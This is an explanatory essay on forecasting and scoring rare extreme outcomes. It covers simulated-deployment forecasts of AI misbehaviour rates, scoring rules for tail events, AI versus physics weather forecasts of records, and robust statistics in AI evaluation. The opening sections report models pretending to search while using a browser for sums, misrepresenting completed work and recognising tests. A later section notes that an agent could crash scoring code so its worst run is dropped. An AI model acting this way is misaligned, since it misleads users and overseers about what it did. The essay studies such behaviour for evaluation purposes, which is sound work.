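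OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

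The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was much bigger than the median error. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out whether the errors came from changes in users or from an unrealistic simulation, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so those came from the simulation. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This supports the assumption that the next deployment will resemble the last one, at least for common behaviours in successive versions of the same chat product.

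The same stability makes the forecasts less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation had a clearer advantage among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of those simulated by replay as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test cases. By this measure, the simulated conversations resembled real use much more closely than the conventional tests did.

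Sheahan and Carroll studied a larger mismatch by replacing recent private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. 95% of the forecasts were still within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. These older chats contain few long tasks with tools, so they resemble a test set that lacks a cluster.

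Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its actions depend on files and services that change, and an unreleased model could damage them. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. A model used to distinguish real from simulated records chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. GPT-5.4's rates of bad behaviour in simulation were also similar to its real ones.

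None of these comparisons measures the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it, as Kim and colleagues did with maths problems. They add that even this could miss failures that depend on abilities a new model's predecessors lacked, because the old conversations may never prompt the model to use them.

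## Can a scoring rule reward good forecasts of extreme events?

A forecast of a rare disaster is hard to judge because most of the time nothing happens. Scoring only the disasters that did happen rewards forecasters who predict disaster every day. Better scores can reward an honest forecast of how likely a loss is to exceed a fixed level, or of how large the worst losses are on average. But no score can reward a correct report of the tail index. Different scores can also rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, as happened in 2026 with AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather.

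### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the case as an example of judging forecasters only after an extreme event. If forecasts are judged only after disasters, always predicting disaster is a good strategy, and skilled forecasters look incompetent.

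They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster reports the predictable part, an "unconditional" forecaster always reports the long-run average of 0, and an "extremist" reports the predictable part plus 2.5.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
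|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes because those outcomes are partly luck. These outcomes average 2.06, but their predictable part averages only 0.69, so the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average. The extremist's forecast is only 1.1 too high. If the unpredictable part is small enough, the perfect forecaster wins on the largest outcomes too.

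If a forecast is scored by squared error only when the outcome Y exceeds a threshold t, the best report is E[Y | Y > t], the average of the outcomes above t. Suppose a forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 35°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The record is 40°C, and her forecast is scored only if the temperature exceeds it. She thinks a new record has a probability of 0.6%, but her best report is 40.6°C.

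Choosing cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes can also encourage forecasters to misreport what they expect. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes an agency that might compare two rain forecasters only on hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. Suppose one forecasts no rain and the other, who has seen that forecast, expects 15 mm. The hour won't count if she reports 15 mm, so she has a reason to report 20 mm and include an hour in which she will probably be closer than her rival.

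### Scoring expected shortfall together with VaR

No score elicits expected shortfall on its own. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst half of cases. A firm that is certain to lose 5 has an expected shortfall of 5. A firm that loses 10 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise also has an expected shortfall of 5, because its worst half consists equally of losses of 10 and 0. If an analyst thinks she is equally likely to be looking at either firm, her worst half contains losses of 10 with probability 1/8 and losses of 5 with probability 3/8, so her expected shortfall is 6.25. But her expected score is the average of the expected scores for the two firms, so a score that makes 5 the best report for each firm also makes 5 her best report.

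A score that elicited expected shortfall would make 5 the best report for each firm. The analyst's expected score is the average of her expected scores for the two firms, so 5 would also be her best report, even though it is not the expected shortfall of her forecast.

Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that a score can elicit expected shortfall if the forecaster also reports VaR, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, explain. For a reported VaR of v, a reported expected shortfall of e and a loss of y, one penalty that works is

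ln e + (v + max(y − v, 0)/β)/e

where β is the share of worst cases and e must be positive. The expected value of v + max(y − v, 0)/β is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. If we call it R, the expected penalty becomes ln e + R/e, which is lowest when e = R.

The bank in the first section had a 99% VaR of €10 million and an expected shortfall of €25 million. If it reports both honestly, in millions of euros, its penalty is 3.6 on a day without a breach, 7.6 on a day with a loss of €11 million, and 364 on a day with a loss of €100 million. Each of those losses would add one to a count of breaches.

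Comparing forecasts with this score still requires a long record. If the bank reports an expected shortfall of €12 million instead of €25 million, its penalty is 0.35 higher on average but 0.30 lower on every day without a breach. The understatement therefore scores better on about 99 days in 100. The penalty also grows in proportion to the loss, so its variance is infinite if the losses have a tail index of 2 or less. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that an erratic average score can make realistic samples too small to compare forecasts.

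### Why no score elicits the tail index

A more basic problem with the tail index, ξ, is that even a tiny chance of a heavy tail determines its value. Suppose losses follow either an exponential distribution, with ξ = 0, or a heavy-tailed one, with ξ = 0.5. If a forecaster gives the heavy-tailed distribution even a one-in-a-billion chance, her combined distribution has ξ = 0.5, because the heavier tail accounts for nearly all the probability of sufficiently large losses.

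A score that elicited ξ would have to make 0 strictly the best report for someone certain of the exponential distribution, and 0.5 the best report for someone who gives the heavy tail a tiny chance λ. No score can do both, because each report's expected score changes only slightly when λ rises from zero to a tiny positive number, so 0 still has a better expected score than 0.5.

Scores can elicit expected shortfall and the variance when other quantities are reported alongside them, but this does not work for the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, the tail index cannot be determined from any finite list of well-behaved quantities that scores can elicit. They point out that this may matter less in practice, because people usually want the tail index only to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall.

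### Scoring every level above a threshold

A forecaster can also report a whole probability distribution. A scoring rule for distributions is proper if reporting one's true beliefs gives the lowest expected penalty. A common example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared error of F(z), known as the Brier score, over all levels z. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the errors at levels above a threshold t.

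Suppose the record is 40°C, and a forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature will be 42°C with probability 10% and 38°C otherwise. The table shows her threshold-weighted CRPS for different reports.

| Reported chance of 42°C | Penalty if it is 42°C | Penalty if it is 38°C | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

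A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes, because days when no record is set also count. If only record days counted, she would do best to report 100%.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster again ranks first on this score, with 0.018, and the extremist ranks last, with 0.575. But the unconditional forecaster, who gives the same distribution every time, scores 0.019, almost the same as the perfect one. The gap is much clearer under the ordinary CRPS, where the perfect forecaster scores 0.46 and the unconditional one 0.57.

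Ignoring everything below the threshold discards information. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores distinguished a normal distribution from a Student-t distribution with the same variance when only about five outcomes fell in the tail. The unweighted logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the density it gave the outcome. For extreme thresholds, this score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. However, one of the two forecasts was exactly right, which favours the logarithmic score.

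### Tail errors that cost almost nothing

Brehmer and Strokorb use a mixture to prove that every proper score for whole distributions can miss a very large error in the tail. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty of forecast F when outcomes follow G. Suppose G is the true distribution, F has a heavier tail, and H is a mixture that gives F a small weight λ and G the rest.

1. If outcomes followed H, reporting H would be at least as good as reporting G.
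2. Outcomes from H come from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ, so both expected penalties split into a G part and an F part.
3. When outcomes follow F, no forecast beats F, so H's penalty in that part is at least S(F, F).

Together these give

S(H, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F))

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty for reporting H instead of the truth shrinks to zero as λ does. But H has the heavy tail of F however small λ is.

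The CRPS penalizes leaving out a heavy tail as little as it penalizes inventing one. Suppose daily losses are exponential with a mean of 1, except that one day in 1,000 brings a loss from the same Pareto law as System B's failures, with a minimum of 10 and an index of 1.1. A forecaster who ignores those days understates the average loss by 10%. She also considers a loss above 100 practically impossible, when it happens about once in 12,600 days. Yet her expected CRPS is only 0.003% worse than if she had forecast the true distribution. Counting only loss levels above 10 raises the difference to 0.008%. The difference is so small because the CRPS squares errors in probability, which turns an error of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million.

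The logarithmic score does penalize this omission. If a loss of 100 occurs, her penalty is 100 points, while a perfect forecaster's is about 14. But the score barely penalizes the opposite mistake. If losses are always exponential and she wrongly adds a one-in-a-million chance of the Pareto law, her average penalty rises by at most a millionth of a point.

### Tail calibration

Scores rank forecasters, but a user may also want to know whether a forecaster's probabilities for extreme events match what happens. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) divides this question into two checks for a high threshold t.

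The first concerns occurrence, and divides the share of outcomes that exceed t by the average forecast probability of exceeding it. If a forecaster gives an average probability of 1% and 2% of outcomes exceed t, the ratio is 2, and she has underestimated how often outcomes exceed t.

The other check tests severity. For every outcome above t, it finds where the excess over t fell in the forecast's distribution of such excesses. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the excesses fall in the lowest tenth of that distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. If the forecast tails are too light, too many excesses fall near the top.

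A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. If she gives every large loss half its true probability, the relative chances of different excesses stay correct, so she passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. Allen and colleagues also describe a forecaster who predicts the right number of extremes overall but on the wrong days. Her occurrence ratio is 1, but she badly underestimates the excesses.

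A forecast can pass both checks without being useful. Someone who issues the correct long-run distribution every day passes both but cannot warn anyone about a particular day. The formal definition also lets the threshold rise without limit, but a real test can't go beyond the range of the data.

### AI models and record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defines a record as a value beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records on land, counting each grid point and time separately.

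The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days in 2020, but on record-breaking days HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The more a record exceeded the previous one, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were capped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. A Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) quoted one of them as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

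GraphCast and similar models learn by minimizing squared error, so they forecast something close to the mean. Their underestimates can therefore grow as outcomes become more extreme, even if nothing caps the forecasts. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, even the perfect forecaster is too low by an average of 1.3 when the outcome is 2, and by 2 when it is 3.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they raised or lowered each model's forecasts by a multiple of their standard deviation, then counted how many records were correctly forecast and how many forecast records actually occurred. For any share of records correctly forecast, HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast. This is better evidence than the errors on record days, because a model cannot score better just by forecasting more extremes. But the test checked HRES against the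 European centre's own analysis of the weather and the AI models against a different reconstruction, ERA5, so the models were not predicting the same set of records.

### Two ways to weight squared error

Zhang also co-wrote a paper that reached a different conclusion in October. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, on the same 2022 forecasts and reference data, changing only the score.

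One score was the outcome-weighted squared error, which averages (x − y)² over only the cases in which the outcome y broke a record. It ignores false alarms completely. The other was Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which counts every case. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a record t, it is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If neither the forecast nor the outcome exceeds the record, the score is 0. If both do, it is the ordinary squared error.

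If the record is 40°C, forecasting 38°C when the outcome is 42°C is a miss and has a penalty of 4. Forecasting 42°C when the outcome is 38°C is a false alarm and has a penalty of 12. Ordinary squared error would be 16 in both cases, because each forecast is wrong by 4°C.

Taggart interprets the score as the average regret of people who each act when the forecast exceeds their own level, counting only levels above the record. In the example, the forecast misleads people whose levels lie between 40°C and 42°C. If regret is the distance between a person's level and the outcome, the miss causes an average regret of 1°C, because the outcome of 42°C is 0°C to 2°C above their levels. The false alarm causes an average regret of 3°C, because the outcome of 38°C is 2°C to 4°C below them.

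The ratio of three applies when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides. It follows from requiring the score to still reward forecasts of the mean, which rarely exceeds a record. It doesn't measure how much harm misses and false alarms do in practice.

### The same forecasts, ranked in opposite orders

Under the outcome-weighted score, HRES generally did best for heat, cold and wind records at all lead times. Under the threshold-weighted score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. The rates published by Biegert and colleagues, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, imply the following counts for every 1,000 heat records that occurred.

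| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but gave almost nine times as many false alarms. These false alarms made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted penalty, but the outcome-weighted score did not count them.

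Which model is better then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful, HRES is the better choice for heat when a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and for cold and wind when it is more than about twice as harmful. The ratio may well be above the threshold for a hospital preparing for a deadly heatwave and below it for a farmer deciding whether to harvest early. These thresholds apply only to the raw forecasts. A hospital could instead use Aurora and prepare whenever the forecast came within a degree of the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

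To separate the information in a model's forecasts from how extreme those forecasts are, Biegert and colleagues also converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts. After this recalibration, HRES no longer consistently beat the AI models. Aurora and GraphCast were better for cold records at medium and long lead times, and the differences for wind became small. All the models seemed to contain similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather had the least. The recalibration used the same data as the evaluation, so the results show the best each model could achieve.

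The dilemma doesn't fully explain why HRES beat the AI models on observed records. HRES must have had some advantage other than the one commonly cited, that it produces one possible future while AI models produce an average. Suppose the true forecast distribution has mean m and variance v. For any outcome y, a random draw from that distribution has an expected squared error of (m − y)² + v, which is v more than the error from reporting m. Producing a single random future should therefore have put HRES at a disadvantage on record days too.

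For heat, this could be because HRES tended to forecast too many records. But it forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred. It may have had better information about some records, or benefited from reference data that came from the same physics model. Zhang and colleagues compared 2020 winds with earlier records from ERA5, and found six times as many new records in the European centre's analysis as in ERA5. Many of the records in the centre's analysis are therefore probably due to differences between the two datasets, which HRES could reproduce more easily than a model that had learned mainly from ERA5.

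### Comparing ensembles

Weather services usually run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of results, called an ensemble, shows a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the European centre's 50-member physics ensemble with two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, using temperature forecasts over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

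Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the raw physics ensemble predicted. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

But this comparison also includes only records that happened, so an ensemble can get a better result if its members are spread too widely. Using past errors to correct the physics ensemble's mean and spread, a simple statistical adjustment, reduced its figure to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext2's. The corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred.

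Scores that also count false alarms are therefore better evidence, and AI still does better on them. In forecasts of whether a heat record would occur three days ahead, Brier scores were better than the raw physics ensemble's by 24% for WeatherNext2, 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the corrected physics ensemble. WeatherNext2 also passed the occurrence check almost perfectly, as 0.97 records occurred for every record forecast, compared with 1.48 for the raw physics ensemble. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which includes severity, gave the same ranking.

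Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also using weather from 2022. Two days ahead, all four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics ensemble for temperature records, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. But about 99% of WeatherNext2's improvement for heat came from cases in which no record occurred. When heat records did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it does little to help someone who mainly wants to know how hot a record day will be.

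### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature at every point on Earth, so all these comparisons depend on reconstructions that combine observations with a physics model. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European centre's own analysis, but only 317,268 appear in both.

The choice of reference data changes the rankings. The main comparison by Wessel and colleagues used the centre's analysis, which WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen had also been trained on. When scored against ERA5 instead, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. In 2020, an AI ensemble trained on ERA5 clearly ranked first against ERA5 but last against the centre's analysis.

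Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar reversal when they repeated the comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They scored the same forecasts of the same temperature records, two days ahead, against two references. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the centre's analysis.

Even the direction of an error can depend on the data. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast too few heat records. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 and looked at heat far beyond the old records. They found that the ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many of these extremes as occurred, but their result rests on only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

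Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both reconstructions also use data from weather stations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But 50–52% of station records were above every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The AI ensembles still did better, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 9–17% and 39–45%.

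### Wind, rain and a single year

The case for AI is weaker for wind. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues beat the physics ensemble on wind records by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini, a small model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, and for winds far beyond the old records, only one AI ensemble was still better. In the repeated comparison of single forecasts, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference data they used, whereas the temperature results depend on that choice. The wind result is still subject to the forecaster's dilemma.

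There is less evidence about rain. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, included rain and air pressure in a comparison for 2020. After recalibrating every model in the same way, they found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings. Their grid points were 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km at the equator, which is too far apart to capture a local cloudburst. Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

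All three October papers rely mainly on forecasts for 2022. Many of the hundreds of thousands of records are not independent, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points for several days. Biegert and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if scores at different points and times were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The European centre has also increased the resolution of its physics ensemble since 2022.

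These comparisons also do not show whether AI models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

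## Do robust statistics cure the problem or conceal it?

An average that counts every loss at its full size can depend almost entirely on one case. Robust statistics offers several replacements for the average that are much less sensitive to a few extreme values. They help when the extreme values are mistakes in the data. When the extreme values are real losses, robust summaries hide them, much as a pass rate does. They also can't make up for a sample too small to contain the losses that matter.

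### Nine trips, one enormous overrun

Suppose an AI agent books nine business trips, which go over budget by €3, 5, 4, 6, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 900. The mean overrun is €104, although eight of the nine are €7 or less. Three robust summaries are much lower:

- The median is €5.
- A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Without the lowest and highest values, the average is €4.86.
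- Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In blocks of three, the averages are €4, €4.33 and €303.67, so the result is €4.33.

The table shows what happens if only the last overrun changes. A trip passes if it is no more than €10 over budget.

| Summary | Last overrun €9 | Last overrun €900 | Last overrun €9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
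| Mean | €5 | €104 | €1,000,004 |
| Median | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| Trimmed mean | €4.86 | €4.86 | €4.86 |
| Median-of-means | €4.33 | €4.33 | €4.33 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The breakdown point of a summary is the smallest share of the data you would have to replace to move it as far as you liked. Replacing one of the nine values is enough for the mean. The median takes five, the trimmed mean takes two, and median-of-means takes two if they are in different blocks. A pass rate never breaks down in this sense, because it always stays between 0 and 100%.

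The influence function measures the effect of adding a tiny share ε of cases that all have the value x. For a summary T of a distribution F, it is

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)) / ε, as ε → 0

where δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean μ this gives x − μ, which has no limit. For a pass rate p, the new rate is (1 − ε)p + ε if x passes and (1 − ε)p if it fails, so the influence is 1 − p or −p. In a test of n cases, changing one case moves the pass rate by at most 1/n, however severe the failure.

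### A bad reading or a real loss

We can't tell from the nine numbers whether the last trip was really €900 over budget or was €9.00 over and someone left out the decimal point. If it was €9.00, the true mean is €5, and all three robust summaries are within €0.67 of it. If it was €900, a company that sets aside €5 per trip has €45 to cover €936.

Discarding extreme values works best for repeated measurements of one fixed quantity. In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed how long light took to travel a fixed distance. His 66 readings average 26.2 nanoseconds above a baseline of 24,800. Without the two lowest, they average 27.75, which is closer to the modern value of about 33. Since light takes the same time on every run, those two readings had to be mistakes.

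Losses are different, because a €900 overrun may be real rather than a faulty measurement of a €5 one. For System B in the first section, trimming the largest 1% of failures would remove about two-thirds of the error that all its failures add.

### How to check an extreme result

An evaluator who finds a disastrous result should start by comparing the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, with the final state of the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this because a transcript shows whether the agent made a genuine mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. One fault was a grader that penalised 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

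The next step is to have a person or a different grader regrade the same transcript. The agent's behaviour is then fixed, so if the verdicts differ, at least one grader is wrong.

Rerunning a task helps separate a broken task from an occasional failure. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 programming problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The model may have been at fault in the other 40% or so.

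A failure that doesn't recur may still be real. If an agent deletes a database in 1% of its runs, there is a 53% chance that 64 reruns will include no deletion. An evaluator who dismissed the original result because the reruns were clean would discard the kind of failure she needed to find.

She should also check some passes, because rechecking only failures corrects errors in one direction and makes the model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, at about 30%. Engineers in that audit found that in 9.4% of tasks the main fault was tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

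Leaving crashed runs out of a score can hide an agent's worst failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a wrong or badly formatted answer as a failure, but excludes a case if the grader gives no usable verdict or the scoring code breaks. One right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict therefore give an accuracy of 50%. Excluding cases is reasonable if the measurement is at fault. But an agent could crash the scoring code by deleting files it needs, and the average would then omit the agent's worst run. Inspect logs such errors, so an evaluator can look for them. In one test of office automation, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead gives a task that ends in an error a score of 0.

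If nobody can establish what happened, the evaluator can publish the average both with and without the doubtful case.

### What median-of-means can guarantee

Even when every value is correct, a sample average can be far from the true mean because the sample happens to include one very large loss. Median-of-means limits this problem because one such loss can distort only one block's average.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives the proof. Suppose the losses are independent, have a finite standard deviation σ, and are split into k blocks of m. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average has at least a 75% chance of being within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of these averages can be further away only if at least half of them are, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8).

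If δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error and the blocks number about 8 ln(1/δ), the guarantees for n losses are

median-of-means: error ≤ σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

ordinary mean: error ≤ σ√(1/(δn))

If the chance of a larger error is set at one in a million, the error bound is 21σ/√n for median-of-means and 1,000σ/√n for the ordinary mean. The median-of-means bound is about four times the 4.9σ/√n that normal data would give. But at 95% confidence, the ordinary mean has the better guarantee, 4.5σ/√n against 9.8σ/√n. Median-of-means has the better guarantee only above about 99.4% confidence.

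Both are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2017) showed that in large samples the standard error of median-of-means is about 25% larger than the ordinary mean's, if the average cubed deviation from the mean is finite and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. This loss of precision is small given the protection median-of-means offers against a rare, very bad estimate.

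### When the variance is infinite

If the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not, and averages settle down much more slowly. Under a Pareto law with minimum m, the size that a loss exceeds with probability 1/n is m × n^(1/α). One loss of that size changes the average of n losses by

m × n^(1/α) / n = m × n^−(1−1/α)

A sample of n losses may include none that large, or several, so its average is typically wrong by roughly this much. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite.

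| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Share of the mean from the largest 1 in 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times as much | 1% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 10% |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 32% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 53% |
| 1.05 | 2.1 million times | 72% |

At a tail index of 1.1, about 93% of losses are below the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) also notes that most observations fall below the mean under the "80/20" power law, and argues that for such distributions the law of large numbers works too slowly to be useful in practice.

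Median-of-means has the same slow rate. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no estimator can guarantee a faster one for every distribution with tails this heavy. Their argument compares two distributions that are likely to produce identical samples. For example, suppose one system never causes a loss, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €1 million on each run, an average loss of €100 per run. The second system has a 61% chance of causing no loss in 5,000 runs. If it causes none, the two systems have identical records, so any formula gives both the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least €50 for one of them.

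Extra assumptions can get around this limit. An analyst who knew that losses followed an exact Pareto law could estimate α from all of them and calculate the mean, and her error would shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n. But she would be inferring the size of rare losses from common ones, which failed when Wang tried it with factual errors. The mean is also very sensitive to α. With a minimum loss of 10, the mean is 110 if α is 1.1 and 210 if α is 1.05.

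*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) proposes averaging the medians of many blocks and reports a faster rate than median-of-means, even for distributions that have no mean. This is useful if errors are symmetric around the true value, because the median then equals that value. It does not help with one-sided losses such as System B's failures, where an average of medians from large blocks would settle near 19, the typical failure, although the mean is 110.

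### Why the middle block is usually too low

Median-of-means has a similar bias when losses are skewed. Suppose 1% of runs cost €10,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the mean is €100 per run. An evaluator divides 1,000 runs into 20 blocks of 50. Each block has a 61% chance of containing no loss, so the median of the block averages is usually zero. The ordinary average of the same 1,000 runs would usually be between €70 and €130.

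An estimate of zero is consistent with the guarantee. The standard deviation of these losses is €995, so the guarantee allows an error of up to €281, nearly three times the mean.

Minsker and Strawn trace this bias to the asymmetry of the block averages and show that larger blocks reduce it. With five blocks of 200 runs, the middle block most often contains two losses, which gives the correct €100. But five blocks protect much less against extreme samples than twenty do.

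The bias shrinks far more slowly as blocks grow when the variance is infinite. System B's failures have a true mean of 110, but the median of the block averages is about 61 with blocks of 1,000 failures and only about 84 with blocks of a million. The ordinary average of 100,000 failures is also usually too low, at around 77. Dividing those failures into 100 blocks of 1,000 and taking the median of the block averages lowers the estimate to about 61. Median-of-means prevents the large overestimates that the ordinary average sometimes gives, but it makes the usual underestimate worse.

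### How AI evaluations combine scores

Robust averages became popular in reinforcement learning, where researchers often compare algorithms on many games with only a few runs of each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the middle half. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and requires fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used the interquartile mean because extreme scores can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends it.

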